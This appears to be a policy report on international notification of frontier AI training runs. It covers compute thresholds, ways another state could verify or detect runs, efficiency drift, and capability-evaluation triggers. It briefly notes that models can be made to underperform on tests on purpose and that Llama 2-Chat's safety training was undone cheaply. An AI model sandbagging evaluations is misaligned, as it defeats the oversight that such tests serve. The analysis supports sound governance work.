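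| European Commission guidelines | More than a third of the original model's training compute | Non-binding interpretation of the Act | A company that modifies the model takes on a developer's duties |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | In force since January 2026 | A public report at release and reports of critical safety incidents to the state; a published safety framework from companies with revenue above $500 million |
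| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Similar duties, with incident reports to the state within 72 hours |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Issued October 2023, revoked January 2025 | Reports to the federal government on current and planned training, security measures and test results |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² FLOP; 10²⁴ FLOP | Treaty draft | Monitoring; prohibition |
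| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP; 10²⁷ FLOP | Proposal | Licensing; prohibition |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ FLOP; 10²⁷ FLOP | Proposal | Licensing; prohibition |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | Proposal | Prohibition |

The thresholds in the laws differ by a factor of ten, and those in the drafts by a factor of 100,000. Much of that spread comes from different aims. The EU wants to identify the most advanced models, and its 10²⁵ FLOP threshold creates a legal presumption that a developer can try to rebut with evidence about the model. Scher and colleagues want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. Their monitoring would begin below the amount of compute used to train very modest models. The Commission's guidelines list eight models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters, all trained with more than 10²² FLOP.

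Three of the drafts also limit the size of computing clusters. Scher and colleagues would monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would need 18 days to perform 10²² operations and almost five years to perform 10²⁴, so a limit on hardware helps enforce the limit on training. Executive Order 14110 also covered both training and hardware, and required companies to report clusters with a theoretical speed above 10²⁰ FLOP/s, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s.

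The EU has been discussing a higher threshold since at least mid-2025. In July 2025, Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted one to reduce the burden on their own companies. Erben and colleagues recommended 10²⁶. The Commission can raise the threshold itself through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. An internal note listed a review among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April, it still had not committed to an update, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). Changing a compute threshold evidently takes time even when one institution can do it alone.

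Setting a threshold is difficult partly because nobody outside the companies knows exactly how many models it would cover. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of models, had identified more than 30 above 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025. Far fewer had passed 10²⁶, and xAI's Grok 3, released that February, was probably the first. Projections vary widely. Erben and colleagues used Epoch AI's data to forecast how many models would have passed 10²⁵ at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, with ranges running from 25 to 2,007. In April 2026 Bertuzzi wrote of "tens of models" expected to cross the threshold in the coming months.

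Outsiders have no reliable estimates of the compute used to train the closed frontier models of 2026, whose developers keep the weights and training details private. The companies rarely publish a figure, so outsiders can only guess from the size of a company's data centres or from a model's test scores. Any claim that a 10²⁶ threshold would produce a given number of notices a year, such as fifteen, therefore relies on guesses about the models the notices would cover.

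Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators set the threshold to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models and review it twice a year. Since the compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, a threshold meant to last six months has to allow for a doubling. They also consider an automatic rule that would keep the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. This is attractive for a treaty because states would not have to ratify each change, a step that delayed Espoo's revised list for 13 years. But someone would have to establish the size of the largest run, and a leading company could influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose.

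### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler give the fullest explanation of why to use compute even though the threshold is so hard to set. They accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for danger and recommend it only for picking out models that deserve a closer look. More precise tests should then determine what precautions a developer must take.

Their argument begins with the link between compute and ability. Researchers have found that as training compute grows, a language model's errors in predicting text fall along a fairly regular curve, and models that predict better tend to be more capable across many tasks. More capable models can do more damage when misused, and because people rely on them more, their failures also do more harm. Developers can't easily avoid the rule by using less compute, because the same methods would then produce a weaker model.

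The practical advantages matter at least as much for notification. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts and knows the total before release. No other common measure is available so early, because nobody can test a model before it exists or count its users before it has any. Compute is also easy to calculate, and because large amounts of it are expensive, a high threshold exempts universities and small companies. Heim and Koessler add that outsiders such as cloud companies can check it without learning how the model works.

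In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that the link between compute and ability is increasingly unpredictable, with smaller models often outperforming larger ones, and that the official thresholds have no clear scientific basis. Erben and colleagues largely concede both points. They reply that the European Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP if its capabilities or impact warrant it, and that a threshold for finding the largest models need not correspond to any fixed level of danger. Heim co-wrote both studies, so their agreement is not independent support. The reply is still a good one for domestic regulation, but a treaty with only a compute trigger would have no such alternative, and Hooker's objection would apply to it in full.

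Regulators could instead set the threshold in money, which would track much the same thing as compute. Erben and colleagues quote an estimate that 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $7 million. But regulators would have to decide whether to include salaries and failed experiments, and adjust the threshold as computing becomes about 1.35 times cheaper each year. Test scores measure ability directly, but they are available only after training, and developers can make a model underperform on purpose.

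The argument for using compute as a first filter is stronger for domestic reports than for automatic notices to other states, because a first filter assumes that a closer review will follow. If a company sends its own government a needless report, officials can review it, conclude that the model is harmless and close the file, but a state can't take back a needless notification once a rival has read it.

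### How another state could check a declared run

Compute is easier to verify in principle than it has been in practice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the rules in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that none of the three had set up an independent technical way to confirm the figures developers report.

The simplest check is to ask for both estimates and compare them. If a state declares a run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP but also lists 50,000 H100s running for two months, the figures can't both be right, because at 40% utilisation that hardware would perform about 10²⁶ operations. This catches careless or crude under-reporting. But honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, and Erben and colleagues would treat only a gap of more than ten times as evidence of a breach. A developer that wanted to understate its total by 40% could also adjust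 both estimates to match.

A state can rely less on the developer by checking electricity use. A facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, so the 29-day run described earlier would consume roughly 7 gigawatt-hours. An inspector with access to the utility's meter could compare the declared run with the electricity used. But meter readings don't show whether the facility was training a model, serving customers or running climate simulations, and Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection raises false alarms.

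Cloud companies have better data when a developer rents chips from them. For billing and maintenance, they already record which chips a customer used, for how long, and how the machines were connected. According to Ansari, software has identified AI training from such records with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, though nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. The records mostly give an upper limit on the size of a run, because a customer may have used the same chips for other work. They are also less useful where the developer belongs to the same corporate group as the cloud company or owns its data centre.

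For another state, the main obstacle is legal. About three quarters of the world's data centres are outside Europe, so even the EU would need foreign governments to cooperate before it could use most cloud records. However, the AI Act applies to any company that places a model on the European market, wherever the company is based, and the Commission can demand documents from it. The Commission may therefore receive compute figures for American and Chinese models without either government sending a notification. A smaller country could copy the rule, but a company might leave that market rather than comply.

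More reliable methods would put the measurement into the hardware. H100 chips already contain counters that track their operations, but the manufacturer designed them to find faults, and anyone who controls the chip's internal software may be able to alter them. Several research groups have proposed tamper-resistant meters instead. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years before enough chips have them, so a treaty signed today could not rely on them before the early 2030s. Another proposal is for inspectors to rerun parts of a declared training run and check that they get the same result. This could confirm that the declared run took place, but not how the developer used its other chips.

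Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about declared facilities. They think permanent inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and the ability to switch everything off would be enough to prevent forbidden training. That may be true for a treaty that bans large runs, where states would be willing to accept heavy burdens for certainty. But it is hard to imagine them accepting foreign inspectors inside their leading companies merely to confirm a number in a notice.

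### How another state could learn of an undeclared run

A large training run needs a large building, so the search for undeclared training begins with hardware. Clusters use different chip models, which analysts convert into "H100-equivalents" to compare them. Satellites reliably find data centres of about 10 megawatts (around 10,000 H100-equivalents) and above, because data centres of that size need rows of cooling towers or large chiller plants that look odd next to a relatively small building. A data centre a tenth of that size can use air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels, and 100 H100-equivalents fit into a shipping container.

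Koopmanschap and Barten take the 10-megawatt figure from a single open study, in which a program searched satellite images for data centres. It found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones, but there were only four of those. Intelligence agencies may do better. The figure is still a rough guide to which thresholds satellites could help enforce. The times below assume a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip and 40% utilisation.

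| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Visible to satellites if nobody hides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 289 days | 8 years | 79 years | No |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years | Probably not |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days | Usually |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | Yes |

Training runs have so far lasted months, and Erben and colleagues report a view that they are unlikely ever to exceed a year. To reach 10²⁶ FLOP within a year, a developer needs about 8,000 H100-equivalents in one place, which is close to the size satellites can detect. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP takes only about 800, and a developer willing to wait a year could house them in a building that looks like a supermarket. Raising the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ would therefore make undeclared runs considerably easier to detect. Detecting runs at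 the 10²² and 10²⁴ thresholds proposed by Scher and colleagues would require some other method.

Even after finding a data centre, a government can't tell from images what its chips are doing. There are also many sites to check. In 2023 researchers estimated that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide exceeded 10 megawatts, and the number must have grown since. A government could at best ask the host state about the largest ones, as OSCE members can about unusual military activity. Developers may also learn to train one model across several small sites, which would undermine the calculation above.

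Sales records can narrow the search. Only a few companies make the essential parts of advanced AI chips, so outsiders can estimate total production fairly well. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million such chips to the companies that own them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China as a whole. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could identify most of the others but would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for. That is ten times the largest cluster in the table, so sales records alone can't rule out even a very large secret run. Determined concealment adds to the problem, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be excluded with full confidence, although one at the upper end would be difficult to hide.

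Governments could also require cloud companies to identify customers who rent large amounts of computing, as banks must do to prevent money laundering. Executive Order 14110 included such a rule for foreign customers of American cloud companies. Washington would have learned about foreign developers training on American hardware, but the rule gave other states no information about American developers. A customer can also split its work between cloud companies so that no single company sees all of it.

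People who work on a secret run may report it, and the EU protects employees who disclose breaches of its AI Act. Whistleblowers know what the chips are computing, which satellites can't show. But a state can't count on a whistleblower coming forward, and an engineer who tells a foreign government about a training run in their own country may face prosecution for espionage.

The last clue is the model's performance. Performance rises with training compute, so investigators can test a model and estimate roughly how much compute was used to train it. If a developer declares 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the model matches others trained with ten times as much, its government would need to explain the gap. The explanation may be innocent, because better methods also produce better models. The check also requires a model that outsiders can use, so it can reveal an undeclared run only after the model is released,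 and not at all if the developer keeps the model to itself.

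## Why a fixed compute threshold loses accuracy

A fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate over time, even if negotiators choose a sensible number and every developer counts honestly. Developers keep learning to get more capability from each operation, so models below the threshold become more dangerous, and some that warrant notice go unreported. Computing also keeps getting cheaper, so more models exceed the threshold, including harmless ones that trigger needless notices.

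### How quickly an ability falls below the threshold

Suppose the training compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year. If the ability first took C operations, then after t years it takes

C / gᵗ

The compute needed for a given ability falls to a threshold T when C / gᵗ = T, where C is the compute first needed, g is the factor by which that requirement shrinks each year, and t is the number of years. Solving for t gives t = log(C/T) / log g. If an ability first needed 10²⁶ FLOP and the threshold is 10²⁵, C/T is 10, so t = 1 / log₁₀ g. At g = 3, that is 1 / 0.477, or about 2.1 years.

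| Yearly efficiency gain (g) | Time for an ability to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP | Compute needed today to match a 10²⁵ FLOP run two years from now |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 years | 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 6 | 1.3 years | 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 16 | 0.8 years | 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 60 | 0.6 years | 3.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a developer two years from now could stay just under the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, triggering no notice, and build a model that would take nearly nine times that much compute today.

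The formula assumes that efficiency improves smoothly and equally for every ability, but Erben and colleagues observe that breakthroughs tend to come suddenly. The compute needed for an ability might stay above the threshold for a year and then drop below it within a month.

The table also shows how long a safety margin would last. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could set a threshold about ten times lower than they otherwise would, to allow for later improvements in post-training. Ordinary efficiency gains would use up that margin in about two years at best and seven months at worst. Espoo's revised list took 13 years to come into force. At a threefold gain each year, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of 1.6 million in that time. Nobody knows whether progress will continue that long, but a treaty that needs ratification for every change couldn't keep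 up with progress at that rate.

### Why estimates of the rate disagree

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development, reports published estimates of g from 3 to 60. The low figure comes from a 2024 Epoch AI study of 231 language models, which measured ability by how well each model predicted text. Epoch AI's later "Rosetta Stone" project put models that had taken different tests on one scale and found somewhat faster progress. The figure of 60 is a December 2025 estimate from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works. MIRI wants governments to keep the option of halting frontier training, and a high rate makes its case more urgent, so the estimate needs an independent check.

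Much of the disagreement is about what to measure. Any estimate of efficiency needs a fixed standard of performance, and Heim and Koessler point out that researchers have not agreed on one. Errors in predicting text are easy to measure but are a weak guide to what a model can do in the world. Test scores are closer to real abilities but can jump. Researchers must also choose whether to test a model before or after post-training, and how much help to give it in the prompt. If post-training that uses little compute doubles a model's score in mathematics, a study based on test scores will record a large gain in efficiency, while a study of text prediction before post-training will record none.

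Whose progress a study measures also matters. A developer repeating what others have done can learn from their published methods and sometimes from their model's outputs, so catching up should take less compute than getting there first. The first model with a new ability will probably be large enough to trigger a notice. The catch-up rate is therefore more relevant to a notification threshold, because it affects how soon others can match that model without triggering one.

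Measuring efficiency at the scale of frontier models would give better evidence, but it means training such models repeatedly with and without each improvement, at a cost Erben and colleagues call prohibitive. They ask whether regulators could fund a few targeted experiments of this kind. Meanwhile, they assume that training compute is growing faster than efficiency, though they stress the uncertainty. Compute is growing four- to fivefold a year, so the assumption holds if g is 3 but fails if it is 6, and most of Barnett's range lies above that.

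If the high estimates are right, an inaccurate treaty threshold will not be the only problem for states. Barnett notes that efficiency gains also reduce the hardware a developer needs. After a tenfold gain, a capability that once took 8,000 H100-equivalents running for a year would take only 800, few enough to avoid detection by satellite. In the extreme case, if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model, he thinks governing AI through compute would become infeasible. He considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, since researchers can't be made to forget a better method.

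### Post-training and distillation

Under the drift formula, the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls steadily. But some methods raise a model's ability while adding very little to its total training compute.

The clearest evidence comes from post-training. Erben and colleagues describe experiments with GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems. Models once needed about 34 billion parameters to answer 80% of them correctly. Researchers then fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters on high-quality synthetic data, which raised its score from 45% to 68% and used about 2% as much compute as its original training. With similar methods, models with 125 million parameters reached 63%. These small models were good at one kind of problem and seem to lack the flexibility of larger ones, so the experiments don't show that a small model can replace a frontier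 model. But a state may still have reason to fear a small model that is good only at helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

Reinforcement learning has brought similar gains to larger models. Erben and colleagues judge that post-training, which used one-fifth of the compute for DeepSeek's R1, improved the model's reasoning far more than that share would suggest. They caution that R1 is a single case.

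A newer, more capable model may take less compute to train than an older one. Epoch AI estimates that this was true of OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, and the less capable GPT-4.5, released that February. It says OpenAI found that extra post-training on a smaller model improved results more efficiently than further pre-training. Epoch AI expected later models to use more compute again. OpenAI has not published the training compute for either model, but if the estimate is right, a threshold between the two totals would have covered GPT-4.5 and missed GPT-5.

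In distillation, one model trains on another's outputs, which are much better material to learn from than ordinary text. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from the Canadian AI developer Cohere, lists distillation among the methods that improve a model without a matching rise in its training compute.

Under the European Commission's exception for distillation, a smaller model's total excludes the compute used to train its parent. If a company trains a parent with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and then distills it into a smaller model using 2 × 10²⁴, the smaller model stays below the EU threshold. Adding the parent's compute would bring the total to 3.2 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. But it would also put every other model distilled from that parent above the threshold, including ones small enough to run on a phone, and most of the resulting notices would be needless.

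The exception does less harm when the parent model triggered a notice, because other states then know that the ability exists. It does more harm when the second model comes from a different country, whose government may not have notified other states about either model.

### Inference compute

A trained model often gets better results when it works on a problem for longer, or makes many attempts and keeps the best. Neither adds to its training compute. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations to write 10,000 tokens, so a thousand attempts of that length take 2 × 10¹⁸. A user could run a thousand attempts on each of five million problems before the total reached 10²⁵ operations.

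*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that training compute no longer determines ability at the frontier because of such methods, software that lets models use tools, and techniques for fitting capable models onto ordinary computers. As an illustration, Ansari writes that an ability requiring 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might require only 10²⁴ in one that compensates by using more compute when it runs. He gives no measurement for this hundredfold reduction, so it should count as a possibility rather than an estimate.

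Cost limits the danger to some extent. Barnett suggests that if a model needs a great deal of inference compute to become dangerous, perhaps only the owners of large clusters could supply it. That would help a government that already monitors those clusters, but not a state waiting for a notice based on training compute, because users choose the amount of inference compute after training and can change it from day to day.

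Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a defence of thresholds, proposes also counting reinforcement learning or even inference compute. Reinforcement learning is easy to include because it happens before the model is finished. Inference compute has no natural end point, so if a treaty counted every operation performed for users, a popular but harmless chatbot would eventually pass any threshold.

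### What the law does about deliberate avoidance

Developers would pursue efficiency gains and better post-training even without a threshold, but some might also choose a method because it keeps them below one. Ansari, drawing on Pistillo and Villalobos, lists four kinds of avoidance: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and relying unusually heavily on inference compute. Distributed training, which spreads a single run over several sites, doesn't change the total compute but makes the run harder to detect.

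The main legal response is to count compute cumulatively, as the AI Act does. Erben and colleagues would count any computation that contributes directly to the final model's parameters unless a rule exempts it. To limit paperwork, they would not require developers to track minor operations in detail if these made up less than 20% of the total, though a regulator could still ask about them. The EU rules on modified models and on designating models below the threshold are further safeguards.

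Cumulative counting works best for fine-tuning and expansion, where the extra operations leave a record. It does not address inference compute. Ansari compared the EU's AI Act, the revoked American executive order and Britain's emerging code of practice, and found that none attaches any duty to inference compute. Erben and colleagues warn that every definition of what counts creates an incentive to build models that meet its wording but defeat its purpose.

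### Hooker's criticism and the reply

The best-known criticism of compute thresholds, Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), predates most of these developments. It calls the thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". At the time, Hooker led Cohere's research arm, and Cohere's policy paper draws on her essay. The company sells AI models, so it has an interest in how governments regulate them, but her evidence is public and others can check it.

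Much of the evidence that a fixed compute threshold loses accuracy comes from small models outperforming large ones. Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, scored below Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion. Aya 23 8B outperformed BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. Hooker also looked at two years of entries to a public ranking of open models and found that a growing number of models with over 13 billion parameters scored below the best model under that size.

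These comparisons are weaker evidence against compute thresholds than they look, because they compare parameter counts, and training compute depends on both parameters and data. An 8-billion-parameter model uses as much compute as a 180-billion-parameter one if its developer trains it on 22.5 times as many tokens. Many of the models that performed better were also newer and benefited from better methods and data. This is strong evidence of drift and shows that a threshold chosen in one year will be wrong in another, but it does not show that a developer using today's methods can get an equally good model with less compute.

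Her argument about prediction is harder to answer. She points out that researchers have been poor at forecasting which abilities appear at which scale, so no one can justify setting the threshold at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. Heim and Koessler concede most of this. Their own argument runs from compute to text prediction to ability to risk, and they accept that every link is loose. Some abilities get worse with scale before they improve, others seem to appear in jumps, and risk depends partly on how many people want to do harm and how well society can defend itself.

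Heim and Koessler reply mainly that a crude measure can be good enough for a first filter, and that Hooker misjudges this purpose. They also say she describes the existing rules inaccurately. Transformer adds that testing every new model for dangerous abilities would mean thousands of evaluations of models that almost certainly have none, which only the largest companies could afford.

Events have supported Hooker's view of the pace of change. Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually. They thought post-training was unlikely to move a model ahead by several generations or to change the relative ranking of models much. A year later Heim, writing with Erben and colleagues, reported that the correlation between pre-training compute and ability had already weakened. They also found that compute predicts a model's average score over many tasks but is unreliable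 for any single task. This unreliability is a serious weakness in a notification trigger, since other states want warning of particular abilities.

Another of Hooker's objections is out of date. In 2024 no model in use had reached the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, and she took this as a sign that the threshold addressed imagined future risks while ignoring present ones. Grok 3 probably passed it in February 2025, seven months after her essay appeared. Compute evidently still identifies most frontier companies. It is much less reliable for identifying their most dangerous model, and it provides little information about smaller developers who are a year or two behind.

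### Whether the threshold should move down or up

To catch every model with a given ability, the threshold has to fall as fast as efficiency improves. Heim and Koessler treat that rate as an upper limit on how fast it should fall. An ability that justified a notice in 2026 might not justify one in 2029, because society may have adapted by then, for example by using AI to find and fix weaknesses that an earlier model could have exploited.

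There are also reasons to raise the threshold. Governments set thresholds cautiously because they don't yet know which models are dangerous. If tests show that models of a certain size are harmless, notices about them serve no purpose. Computing also gets cheaper. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which cost about $70 million in 2024 by Heim and Koessler's estimate, would cost about $17.5 million in 2028 if prices keep halving roughly every two years. As prices fall, more developers can afford to train a model of a given size, though the model itself is no more dangerous.

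*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that by the end of 2028, 165 models will have passed 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 will have passed 10²⁶, with the number rising faster each year. These are median forecasts, and earlier projections for 2026 varied enormously. If the medians are roughly right, raising the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP would only halve the number of notices by then. Lowering the threshold would bring in many old models as well as new ones, and Erben and colleagues would do so only as a last resort. Old models could be excluded by date, but this would complicate the rule.

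The EU's AI Act offers support for both raising and lowering the threshold over time. It defines the relevant abilities as those that match or exceed those of "the most advanced" models, which suggests a threshold that rises with the frontier. But it also requires the Commission to take account of "algorithmic improvements", which suggests that the threshold should fall.

States negotiating a notification rule need a threshold that rises with the largest training runs if they want early warning of abilities that no model has had before. If they want to know each time another country or company acquires a known dangerous ability, they need a threshold that falls over time. This second aim produces far more notices, and after a few years most of them would concern models that are unremarkable apart from that one ability. A compute threshold is much better suited to early warning of new abilities.

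### Ways of updating the number

Choosing how to update the threshold partly means choosing between those two aims. The table starts from a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and a largest known training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, and assumes the largest run grows 4.5-fold a year.

| Method | Threshold after two years |
|---|---|
| No change | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Fixed schedule that divides by three each year | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
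| Effective compute, if efficiency improves threefold a year | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Effective compute, if efficiency improves 60-fold a year | 2.8 × 10²² FLOP |
| One tenth of the largest known run | 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Technical body | Whatever it decides |

A schedule of threshold changes written into the treaty needs no further agreement, so a state can't block a change it dislikes. But it commits everyone to a guess about the future. If negotiators assume a threefold gain each year and the true gain is sixteenfold, the threshold will be 28 times too high after two years. Negotiators could instead schedule only the reviews and leave the numbers open. Erben and colleagues warn that developers may then time their projects and disclosures to suit the review dates. States can also fail to agree at a review, as the OSCE's members did over the Vienna Document. Heim and Koessler wanted American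 officials to re-examine their threshold at least every couple of months, which is hard to imagine among states that must all consent.

Effective compute is meant to account for efficiency by multiplying the actual number of operations by the improvement in methods since a reference date. A run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP after two years of threefold annual gains therefore counts as 1.8 × 10²⁶. This is attractive in theory because the legal threshold never has to change, but in practice every calculation depends on the disputed value of g. With 60-fold annual gains, the same run would count as 7.2 × 10²⁸, which is 400 times as much.

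Heim and Koessler advise against using effective compute in regulation for now, though they think companies can use it internally. One reason is that publishing it alongside ordinary training compute could reveal a company's algorithmic progress. That objection is even stronger for notices between rival states. A count of operations shows how much compute a company used, while effective compute would also show how much better its methods are than everyone else's.

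A rank rule covers the largest few runs, whatever their size. Examples include Erben and colleagues' suggestion to cover the top 10 to 20 models and a threshold at one tenth of the largest run. The number of notices stays manageable and no one has to estimate efficiency. But the rule will produce notices even in a year when every large model is harmless, and a top-20 rule would miss a dangerous model ranked 21st. Ranking by compute can also put an older model above a newer, better one such as GPT-5.

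Hooker proposes ranking models by percentile among those released in a given year, using an index of several measures instead of compute alone. The index would correct some errors of ranking by compute alone, but a model's percentile depends on how many small models other people release. If the rule covers the top 1% and releases rise from 1,000 to 3,000, notices rise from 10 to 30, even if nothing has changed at the frontier. Nobody knows the year's distribution until the year is over, so a state that must give notice before training would have to use the previous year's figures.

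A standing technical body can weigh all this evidence together, and Erben and colleagues tentatively prefer this option for the EU. Its staff would follow the field continuously and could react to a breakthrough within weeks. In an earlier study of hardware, Ansari notes that the AI Act allows for updates but contains no automatic formula, so the Commission already has roughly this role. It has the power to act quickly, but has moved slowly towards a decision on 10²⁶.

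Another difficulty for an international body is that its members would answer to governments with companies to protect. States could limit the body's authority, for example by requiring ratification for any change to the threshold of more than a factor of ten. Erben and colleagues suggest a minimum period between changes, with an emergency procedure for unexpected breakthroughs. The body would also need capability tests to find out whether models below the current threshold are harmless.

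## Notifying on the result of a capability evaluation

States could make the result of a capability test the trigger for notification, rather than using such tests only to adjust a compute threshold. A state would then notify others when an evaluation shows that a model has reached a stated level of dangerous ability, however much compute went into it. Many developers already run tests of this kind. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, compares twelve companies' policies and lists capability thresholds first among their common elements.

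### From test to notice

An evaluation starts from a particular harm, because nobody can test for danger in general. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out the company's thresholds, covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. For each field, the company describes who might cause such harm and how a model could help them. One example is a person with basic technical training who wants to make a known biological weapon.

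Testers can't let anyone build the weapon, so they use substitute tasks. OpenAI divides the process of making the weapon into five stages, from the first idea to release, and tests how much the model helps at each. A model that answers questions about laboratory problems well might still give a beginner little help with the physical work. OpenAI therefore supplements its automated tests with what it calls deep dives, which can include laboratory studies and attempts by experts to misuse the model.

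The next step is elicitation, or drawing out the model's best performance. OpenAI uses the most powerful settings, the best available supporting software and a version of the model that almost never refuses. Refusals are poor evidence of safety, especially once a model's weights are public. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing. OpenAI treats each round's result as a "lower bound" on what the model can do, because others will find better elicitation methods later.

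Before testing, the developer also has to decide what score counts. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds", which are scores that suggest a model may have reached a dangerous level. But the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the framework does not go into the details of the evaluations. Another state therefore could not learn from the framework which score would matter.

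When a model scores high, a group of senior OpenAI staff weighs the score against other evidence, using what the company calls "holistic judgment". The group may find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a deep dive. The company's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), a committee of its foundation's board may oversee such decisions.

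Finally, the company reports the result to its government, which notifies other states. If the deadline runs from the company's judgement, the company can postpone notice by ordering more research, much as a health ministry can under the 24-hour rule for outbreaks. If it runs from the first score above the indicative threshold, notice comes sooner, but some notices will be false alarms. A company can reach a judgement quickly. In August 2026 OpenAI published its concerns about a forthcoming model called Astra one day after reaching its conclusion, which was based on tests from "the past few days", according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

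None of these steps happens if the developer does not test the model. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lets the company skip its full assessment when it gives a model to a few trusted testers and considers the risk acceptable. A treaty would have to state which models developers must test and when. Otherwise, a developer that did not test would never trigger notification, the same gap that the dispute over Costa Rica's road revealed in the rules on cross-border harm.

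### The case for testing the danger itself

A capability trigger depends on what a model can do, which is what worries other states. If a developer learns to train an equally dangerous model with a hundredth of the compute, the model falls below a compute threshold but gets the same score on the evaluation. The trigger can also catch distilled models, small models with strong post-training, and models that become dangerous only with a great deal of inference compute, as long as testers allow them that much. OpenAI already applies its framework to distilled models and minor updates whose abilities rise unexpectedly. A capability trigger also doesn't require notice of a harmless model, even one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP.

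Other states can also do more with a notice about capability than with one about compute. A government that learns of a foreign model able to find unknown flaws in well-protected software can speed up repairs and warn its hospitals. It could not tell from a training compute figure whether to call its cybersecurity agency or its health ministry.

The trigger should also need revising less often, because better algorithms don't change what it takes to make a pathogen or break into a power company. It would still need some revising as defences improve.

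Toh and Jain rank three ways of estimating a model's capability by accuracy and cost. Training compute ranks lowest, followed by general benchmarks and then evaluations of dangerous capabilities. They think these evaluations should carry the most weight in identifying frontier systems. They write about who should have access to a model, but their reasoning applies equally to notification. They want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to make the decision, and an international standards body to publish the criteria.

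At a series of meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety, prominent Chinese and Western scientists have urged states to adopt "tripwires". A tripwire is a specified AI capability that triggers an agreed response when it appears, and that response could be or include a notification. The scientists' support is encouraging because many of them come from China and the United States, the two countries whose agreement matters most, but they do not speak for their governments.

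Companies have moved a little in the same direction. Google DeepMind aims to inform "appropriate government authorities" if a model reaches a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. In most cases this would be a domestic report. The word "unmitigated" also means that a company that trusts its own safeguards would have nothing to report, though other states might want to know about the model in case somebody steals the weights or gets round the safeguards.

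### Three companies' thresholds

States could build on thresholds that developers have already written. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks have already served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. The table paraphrases the thresholds of three leading developers. Those in the third column come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version). In its system cards, the reports that accompany new models, Anthropic calls the two weapons thresholds CB-1 and CB-2.

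| Field | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons, lower level | High: gives novices with basic technical training meaningful help to create a known threat | CB-1: significantly helps people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Tracked level: helps actors with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant but not severe harm |
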